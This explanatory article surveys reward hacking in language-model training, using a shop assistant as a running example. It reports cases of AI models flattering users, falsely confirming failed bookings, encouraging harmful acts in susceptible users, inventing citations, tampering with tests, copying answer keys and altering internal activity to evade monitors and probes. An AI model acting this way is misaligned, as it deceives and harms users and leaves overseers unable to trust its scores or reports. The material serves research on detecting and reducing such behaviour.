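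Live tests can mislead too, because people change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its score by leading users to send prompts it handles well, without getting better at any of them. If an assistant keeps closing conversations about difficult returns, customers may phone about them instead, and the assistant's average rating will rise. A short test can also miss a real improvement, because users may have learned not to ask for things the old version couldn't do.

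### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses favoured pleasing users over giving good advice. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened.

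The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considers often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, and this probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

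Changes that look harmless separately can reverse a preference when combined. Suppose the main reward signal gives 0.8 to a reply that corrects the user and 0.5 to one that agrees with him. Two new signals each give 0.3 to the correction and 0.9 to the agreement, and each takes 20% of the total weight. (These numbers are invented.)

| Reward | Reply that corrects | Reply that agrees |
|---|---|---|
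| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| With one new signal | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| With both new signals | 0.60 | 0.66 |

A developer who tests each new signal separately would see the correction win both times. Only the combination makes agreement the better choice.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well.

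The live tests used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly measured what the training had rewarded. If users give a thumbs up to flattery, flattery improves both the reward and the test results. The expert testers didn't rely on thumbs ratings, which may be why they noticed something the other measures didn't show.

Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to be willing to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when live tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first. The company's explanation doesn't include a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much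 of the change in behaviour that signal caused.

Sycophancy also appears after training that doesn't use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models from five families, taken at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, whereas every version with further training did so to some extent. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so approval isn't necessarily the only cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that preference training contributes because flaws in human feedback can lead a model to put agreement before accuracy.

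### Treating susceptible users differently

The Meta and OpenAI reports describe changes averaged over many users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to treat some users worse than others. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, and had other language models play the users and give thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make replies with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely.

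In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. Users rated the false claim well because they couldn't yet know it was false.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers designed some users, called susceptible, to reward encouragement and the rest to reward responsible advice. The susceptible users' background information suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to behave appropriately with everyone else.

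A simple calculation shows why training can favour this. Suppose 98 out of 100 users give +1 for responsible advice and −1 for encouragement, and the other two do the reverse.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Responsible advice for everyone | 0.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | −0.96 |
| Encouragement only for the two susceptible users | 1.00 |

Treating everyone responsibly earns almost the full reward, but treating the two susceptible users differently earns slightly more. The model can learn to do so if anything in the conversation identifies them. The effect persisted when the researchers marked the two groups of users without using the word "gullible" or a similar description.

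Average results hide such behaviour. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the false booking confirmations, but the assistant then steered more users away from booking.

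All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems. Most real users don't reveal their weaknesses in a short description. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, because training on longer ones was unstable. The experiments show that approval training can produce targeting when the feedback has these flaws, but they don't measure how often this happens in products. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result wasn't limited to one model.

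A later study, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), trained models on the satisfaction of a mixed population of users, some of whom were at fault in the situation they described. When the type of user was hidden, the models became more willing to endorse everyone, including users who explicitly asked them not to. They could still distinguish users who were at fault from those who weren't, but their threshold for taking a user's side was lower. When users' traits were visible, the study also found targeting.

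Hiding customer profiles from the shop's assistant may therefore prevent targeting without preventing general leniency. Suppose a customer broke his headphones and wants to hear that the shop owes him a refund. An assistant with a profile showing that he rewards agreement may agree only with him and customers like him, while an assistant without one may become more willing to promise refunds to everyone.

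### Rating a conversation after its consequences

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that most human preference datasets capture what people want in the short term. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) adds that a single rating given during a conversation can mislead if the consequences come later. One solution is to let people see the outcome before they rate the conversation.

In *RLHS*, a Princeton University study, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping assistants. A customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, had to choose among three products or buy nothing. Only the assistant could see all the product details. A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations to produce the training data. In one version it rated them immediately, and in the other, called hindsight simulation, it was first shown how the decision had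 turned out.

The researchers also scored how good each decision was. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying €500 when the cheapest suitable product was €400 scored 0.8.

When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the quality of decisions fell below zero. The assistant learned, for example, to claim that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and the quality of decisions rose.

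Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and could return it. Everyone then rated the assistant again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
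| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A survey at the end of the conversation would have found almost no difference between the two assistants. After participants learned the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a point. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with the quality of the decision. But the purchases were hypothetical, and participants chose from a few fixed questions with prepared answers, so the size of the difference may not be the same in real shopping.

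The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed. Calling a television 8K may persuade the customer to buy it, but doesn't change the resolution in the simulated outcome. The simulation can still be inaccurate, but the assistant can't benefit from making the customer too optimistic.

In the headphones example, a simulator could cover the month after the chat. The customer who heard "14 days" returns the headphones in time and gives a 4. The customers who heard "30 days, no problem" try to return them on day 20, are too late and give a 1. With one correct rollout and four wrong ones, the ratings are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The correct answer gets an advantage of +2.0 and each wrong answer gets −0.5, the same as with the retrieval reward.

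This assumes that every customer who hears "30 days" waits too long. Those who return the headphones in the first two weeks never discover the mistake and still give a 5. If a share q of customers waits longer than 14 days, the wrong answer gets an average rating of

5(1 − q) + 1q = 5 − 4q

This is below 4 only if q is greater than 25%. If fewer customers wait that long, even accurate hindsight ratings favour the wrong answer.

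The simulator also needs the correct limit, 14 days, and if that is available, a program could compare the assistant's answer with it directly. Hindsight is more useful for questions without a reference answer, such as whether a pair of headphones will suit a noisy office. In that example, the simulator must realistically model how the headphones perform and what would bother the customer.

A shop can also decide which ratings to trust. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, recommends relying on a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. For example, a customer's thumbs up is good evidence that the assistant has sent him a return label, which he can check immediately, but not that the returns period is really 30 days, which he can't see. The study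 also suggests learning from what users do next, such as returning a product or repeating a request, but leaves open whether this would work over long periods.

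## How coarse rewards are gamed, and what reduces it

A coarse reward gives the same score to outcomes that its designer would rank differently. Exact match gives a 1 for "14 days" whether the assistant read the returns page, remembered the figure or guessed it. When several kinds of behaviour can earn the same score, training favours the one that earns it most often. If searching produces the right answer in 60% of rollouts and answering from memory in 70%, training on exact match will push the assistant to stop searching, although only the search gives the customer a page to check. The farewells that earned hearts at Meta also spread because they were an easy way to earn reward.

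### A grader with one weak spot

A model judge causes a similar problem if it makes most of its mistakes on one kind of answer. Suppose a judge passes every correct answer, 2% of ordinary wrong answers, and 60% of wrong answers written in one particular style. A policy that answers normally and is right 40% of the time earns an average of

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.412

A policy that always uses the style and is never right earns 0.60. If the policy can predict which questions it will answer correctly, it earns more by answering those normally and using the style for the rest.

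| Policy | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers normally | 40% | 0.412 |
| Always uses the style | 0% | 0.60 |
| Uses the style only when it doesn't know the answer | 40% | 0.76 |

An audit before training would probably miss this. If one in a hundred wrong answers uses the style, a reviewer who checks 500 wrong answers will find about 13 that the judge passed, an error rate of 2.6%. The judge looks reliable because the policy rarely uses the style yet. Once training makes the style common, the same judge passes up to 60% of wrong answers.

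The style spreads fastest on hard questions. If the policy never finds the right answer to a question, its ordinary attempts nearly always score 0, and GRPO produces no update when every attempt in a group scores 0. If one wrong answer in a group of five then passes because of its style, it gets an advantage of +2.0, the same as the correct answer in the headphones example.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

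Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if a change from some policy π′ to another policy π can raise the proxy and lower the true reward:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is the average true reward and J₂ is the average proxy reward. Unless one reward is constant, a pair is safe across all policies if and only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order, which a coarse proxy doesn't do.

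A tie between two outcomes doesn't violate the definition by itself, but it can when a policy chooses its answers at random. Suppose the true reward to the shop is 1 for "14 days" with instructions for starting the return, 0.6 for a curt "14 days", and 0 for a wrong answer. The retrieval reward, which is the proxy, gives 1, 1 and 0. A policy that gives the full answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time scores 0.8 on both measures. Switching to a policy that always gives the curt answer raises the proxy to 1 but lowers the true reward to 0.6. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, explains the general result with similar mixtures of the best and worst policies.

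A simplified reward can be safe when the policy can choose only among a finite number of fixed behaviours. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms. If all three rooms are equally valuable, a reward for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A reward for only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts clean rooms, ignoring differences in their value, is safe if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning only the third, which is worth more. A language model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so it isn't limited to a finite set of fixed behaviours, and these exceptions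 are of little help to someone training an assistant.

The definition from *Correlated Proxies*, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is less strict. It counts a correlated proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than a reference policy, such as the model before training. If the shop's assistant began with half full answers and half wrong ones, its true reward would be 0.5, and always giving the curt answer would raise it to 0.6. This definition wouldn't count that as hacking, even though the assistant could have learned a better policy. Going from 40% correct answers to none, as in the grader example, counts as hacking under either definition.

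### Correct answers without the intended work

Several studies from 2026 examined how trained models reached their scores. They show behavior that an answer check misses, but not whether training on a reward caused it.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for cases where a model reached the correct answer to a science problem but skipped the step the problem was meant to test. One problem asked for six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. A model estimated the size of the primes from the sixth root, then tried nearby primes until their product matched. Such shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on a set of very hard questions. Depending on the model, they accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of credited answers. The real shares are probably higher, because the automatic detector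 found only 61% of the shortcuts experts had identified.

A customer who gets the right returns period may not care how the assistant found it, but a developer who uses the score to measure reasoning will overestimate how well the model reasons. Ren and colleagues also tried instructing the model not to use shortcuts and allowing it to abstain. On a set of hard mathematics problems, reported accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of problems solved correctly without a shortcut also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

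In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) traced where the values in agents' answers came from. They gave five agents 108 professional tasks and could regrade the results of 97. A program searched for each correct value in the output of code the agent had run and in the material it had read. A model judge could classify a run as gamed if the agent had written a value by hand without computing or reading it, or had copied a value it was supposed to compute.

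The share of gamed runs ranged from 10.3% for Claude Opus 5 to 50.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A run counts as gamed if no computation supports its answer, whether or not the agent intended to cheat. The researchers checked by hand all 63 runs judged as gamed for two of the agents and agreed with every verdict. On a second benchmark, which tests the final state of a computer, the shares were only 4.5% to 12.1%. Those tasks contain few answer values to copy or invent, and the method can't detect code written only to pass the tests.

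### Invented citations

Citations are easy to game if raters don't look them up, because an invented reference can look exactly like a real one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered predictions and then put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 open models. Some had been trained only to predict text, and others had received further training. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation.

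| Prompt | Text prediction only | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Question with a request for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

Asking the further-trained models for a longer answer, without mentioning sources, raised their rate only to about 45%, so length doesn't explain most of the increase. The rates in the first column are low partly because those models rarely cited anything. Naboulsi later added a text-prediction model that behaved more like the others, and its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

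Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It scored the further-trained model's answer higher in 86% of pairs, mostly because that answer had more citations. A reward based on such features would therefore favour the models that invent more citations.

This doesn't prove that rewards caused the problem. Naboulsi had predicted that models' invention of citations would increase most steeply for questions whose real sources are obscure, but it didn't. Most of the increase had also already appeared after the first stage of further training, in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward. They may have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations they don't know. Settling the question would require training the same model with different rewards for citations.

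### Optimising a prompt against a judge

A system can learn to exploit a judge without any change to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. In one system for reviewing contracts, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The model rewriting the instructions found wording that the judge preferred, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% even though the agent was no better at finding problems in the contracts.

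Another failure came from the program that read the scores. A rewrite replaced a judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder, so the judge no longer returned usable ratings. The program recorded each missing rating as 3 out of 5. That score was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier ratings, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken version.

In Wahi's most striking result, agents passed all 47 test cases because the test environment contained the answers. They found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. Without access to those files, they passed only 68.1% of the cases. One case exposed the copying because its author had mistakenly required agents to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do.

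The agents in that case found the files during testing, so it doesn't show that optimisation taught them to look. The judge's preferred wording did emerge from optimisation. Wahi's paper is one practitioner's account, with small test sets and mostly single runs, but it documents mistakes that could also occur in a training system. If such files were present during reinforcement learning, reading them would earn the full reward every time, and training would do little to teach the policy the task.

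### Reward hacking during training

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, observed reward hacking as it developed in training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in three settings with known loopholes, running each version of the experiment ten times. They did not prompt the model to use the loopholes or train it on examples of them.

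In the first setting, the model wrote code and could interfere with the tests that graded it. On the hardest set of problems, the model learned to do this in all ten runs that had no safeguard.

The second setting was a medical chat in which patients suggested a diagnosis that was correct half the time. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. Always agreeing with the patient earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A model that ignores the patient's suggestion has to be right about three-quarters of the time to earn as much. Answering correctly every time would earn the most, but the model learned to agree with wrong suggestions.

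In the third setting, the model wrote short biographies, and its reward was the sum of separate scores for detail, accuracy and quality. It learned to include many more claims, even though more of them were false. These experiments cover only one small model, but they show a flawed reward causing the behaviour, which the evaluation studies can't show.

### Requiring support from a source

One remedy is to give credit only when a retrieved page supports the answer. The SOAR method, which includes a bonus for naming the source of an answer, led to less fabricated evidence than Search-R1. Naboulsi's results show that only asking for sources can make the problem worse, so a program has to check them.

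Citations are difficult to check on the open web. Naboulsi's program searched several databases for each citation, but its results agreed with human labels in only 46% of a sample. It couldn't distinguish an invented work from a real one missing from the databases, and it couldn't check whether a real work supported the claim. Using such a check as a reward would discourage an assistant from citing real but obscure sources. The shop's task is easier because it has a complete list of its own pages, but it would still need to check that the cited page supports the answer.

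Tracing values, as Sediqin and colleagues did, is another way to require support. They tested their method by inserting correct values without any supporting computation into runs the method had cleared. It caught 36 of 38 when nothing in the run accounted for the value, but only 2 of 45 when the agent's code wrote the value out without computing it, because the method treats anything a program outputs as computed. If this check became part of the reward, a policy could earn credit by passing invented values through code.

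### Making one reward a condition for another

When a designer adds two rewards together, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose a biography earns one point for 20 claims, proportionally less for fewer, and up to one point for the share of claims that are true. A biography with five claims, all true, earns 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. One with 20 claims, eight of them true, earns 1 + 0.4 = 1.40.

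Requiring a minimum accuracy solves this. If detail earns points only when at least 90% of the claims are true, the short biography gets 0.25 and the long one gets 0. Multiplying the detail and accuracy scores still favors the long biography, which gets 1 × 0.4 = 0.40, while the short one gets 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. This is because the product rises with the number of true claims and includes no penalty for false ones. For pass-or-fail scores, as in τ-bench, the two methods give the same result.

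Sediqin and colleagues accepted a pass only if the grader confirmed it when run again, the values had a traceable origin, the agent had made no serious false claim about its work, and five repeated attempts gave consistent results. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 met all four conditions. Wahi required every prompt change to pass automatic checks, even if the model judge had approved it. Over about 50 rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes.

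The drawback of adding conditions is a sparser reward. If a policy passes 40% of its attempts at a task and only 19 of every 84 passes meet the extra conditions, its success rate falls to about 9%. The share of groups in which all eight attempts get the same score then rises from about 2% to 47%. This may be why the second of τ-bench's two conditions hindered learning in MUA-RL. A threshold also removes any incentive to exceed it, so a biography that is 90% accurate earns as much for its details as a fully accurate one.

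### Limiting drift

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × drift

Drift is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the grader example, suppose the policy chooses only between answering normally and using the style, which it uses in 1% of answers at the start. The style earns 0.60 − 0.412 = 0.188 more than a normal answer. When reward minus the penalty is highest, the odds of using the style are the starting odds multiplied by exp(0.188/β).

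| β | Answers in the style after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 30% |
| 0.02 | 99% |

A strong penalty keeps the style rare, but because it doesn't depend on whether a change is an improvement, it would equally hold back a good habit that was just as rare and raised the reward by the same amount.

Staying close to the starting model also doesn't make a proxy safe in theory. According to the Alignment Forum summary, the theorem still applies to policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. In practice, Wong and colleagues penalized drift from the starting model in all their runs, and the model still learned to exploit the loopholes. They didn't train without the penalty for comparison, so their results don't show how much it helped.

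### Stopping early

Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which the true reward first rises with the proxy, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Stopping when the true reward peaks would keep the early improvement. Wang, Wei and colleagues took a similar approach with their search agent. They rewarded it for finding evidence at first, but stopped before its answers got worse. This worked slightly better than combining rewards for evidence and answers throughout.

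Developers can't find the peak by watching the training reward, because the training reward keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly, so developers also have to measure it often. In the grader example there may be no useful peak, since the style can spread before the policy gets better at answering questions.

Adding easier questions can postpone the problem. When Wong and colleagues added easier coding problems, the share of unmonitored runs that learned to interfere with the tests fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Honest attempts earn more on easier problems, so a shortcut has less of an advantage. In the grader example, once the policy is right more than about 59% of the time, answering every question normally earns more than always using the style. But if the problems are so easy that every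 rollout succeeds, GRPO again learns nothing from them.

### A separate grader for evaluation

A developer can check whether a score reflects real progress by testing the model on something that training never rewarded. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three data-analysis tasks that raised the score on a public test but failed on a hidden one. In one task, the agent could look up the value for a person or device it had already seen in the training data instead of learning to predict it. This failed on the hidden test, which contained only new people or devices.

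Across seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. In the two tasks that asked for a number, every such run had a larger error on the hidden test. The median increase was about 1.0, compared with 0.01 for the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so these errors don't independently confirm their verdicts, but they show that the public gains weren't real. Telling the agents not to use shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

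A hidden test with known answers is more useful than a second model judge, because different judges can share weaknesses. In three of the coding runs that Wong and colleagues trained against a judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other models not used in training fell by 30 to 34% on the same runs. A developer who used one of them for the final evaluation would also have missed many of the hacks.

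Wahi suggests planting cases that no honest agent can pass, like the one that accidentally exposed the copied answers, so that a perfect score is a warning sign of cheating. These cases belong in the evaluation, not in the training reward. Under GRPO, if all five rollouts on an impossible case are honest, they all score 0 and produce no update, but if one finds the answer key, it gets an advantage of +2.0, which reinforces cheating. Impossible cases also detect only policies that obtain the expected answers, not ones that impress a judge with wrong answers.

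Repeated use can make a hidden test less reliable too. If a developer compares fifty versions and releases the one that scores highest on the hidden test, part of that score is luck, and the test has become another proxy.

### Penalising flagged rollouts

Wong and colleagues tested whether two kinds of monitor could stop the hacking during training. One was a model judge that read the output, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. When a monitor flagged a rollout, the researchers subtracted points from that rollout's reward.

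Most of the coding runs still ended in reward hacking with the simplest version of either monitor. The model learned to present its hacks in ways the judge misclassified. When the penalty came from a probe, the model first exploited the probe's existing errors and later changed its own internal activity so that the probe worked less well.

The researchers then simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. As with satisfaction scores, the policy can exploit a bias toward one particular style but not random errors.

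A penalty can train the policy to hack in ways the monitor misses. Suppose two of five rollouts exploit a loophole and would each earn 1, the other three fail and earn 0, and the monitor flags one of the two hacks. If the penalty is 1, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The unflagged hack gets an advantage of +2.0 and the flagged one gets −0.5, so the update favours whatever distinguished the unflagged hack from the flagged one. The researchers also tried dropping flagged rollouts from training. Here, the unflagged hack would still get +1.7, but nothing would push the policy away from the features that the monitor had flagged. Dropping rollouts prevented the changes in internal activity, although the model still exploited the probe's existing errors. When the monitor was a judge, dropping rollouts brought no benefit.

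Penalty size involves a similar trade-off. Small penalties didn't stop the hacking. Larger ones suppressed it more often, but they also made satisfying the monitor a bigger part of the task. With the largest penalty that scaled with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model whose answers were almost all wrong.

Better monitors helped in the other two settings. The researchers improved the judge by using a stronger model, flagging more rollouts and replacing some hard questions with easier ones. In the medical chat, the improved judge lowered the rate of agreement with wrong suggestions by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biographies, it lowered the rate of hacking by 86.2 points, whereas the simplest judge had made no difference. An improved probe lowered the rate of hacking by only 9 points. Flagging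 more rollouts also penalises more honest ones, which matters most when correct answers are already rare.

Wong and colleagues could measure these effects because they knew each loophole in advance. A developer who doesn't know how the policy is gaming the reward sees only that the monitor flags fewer rollouts, which happens both when hacking stops and when the monitor no longer detects it. To find out which, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged rollouts.
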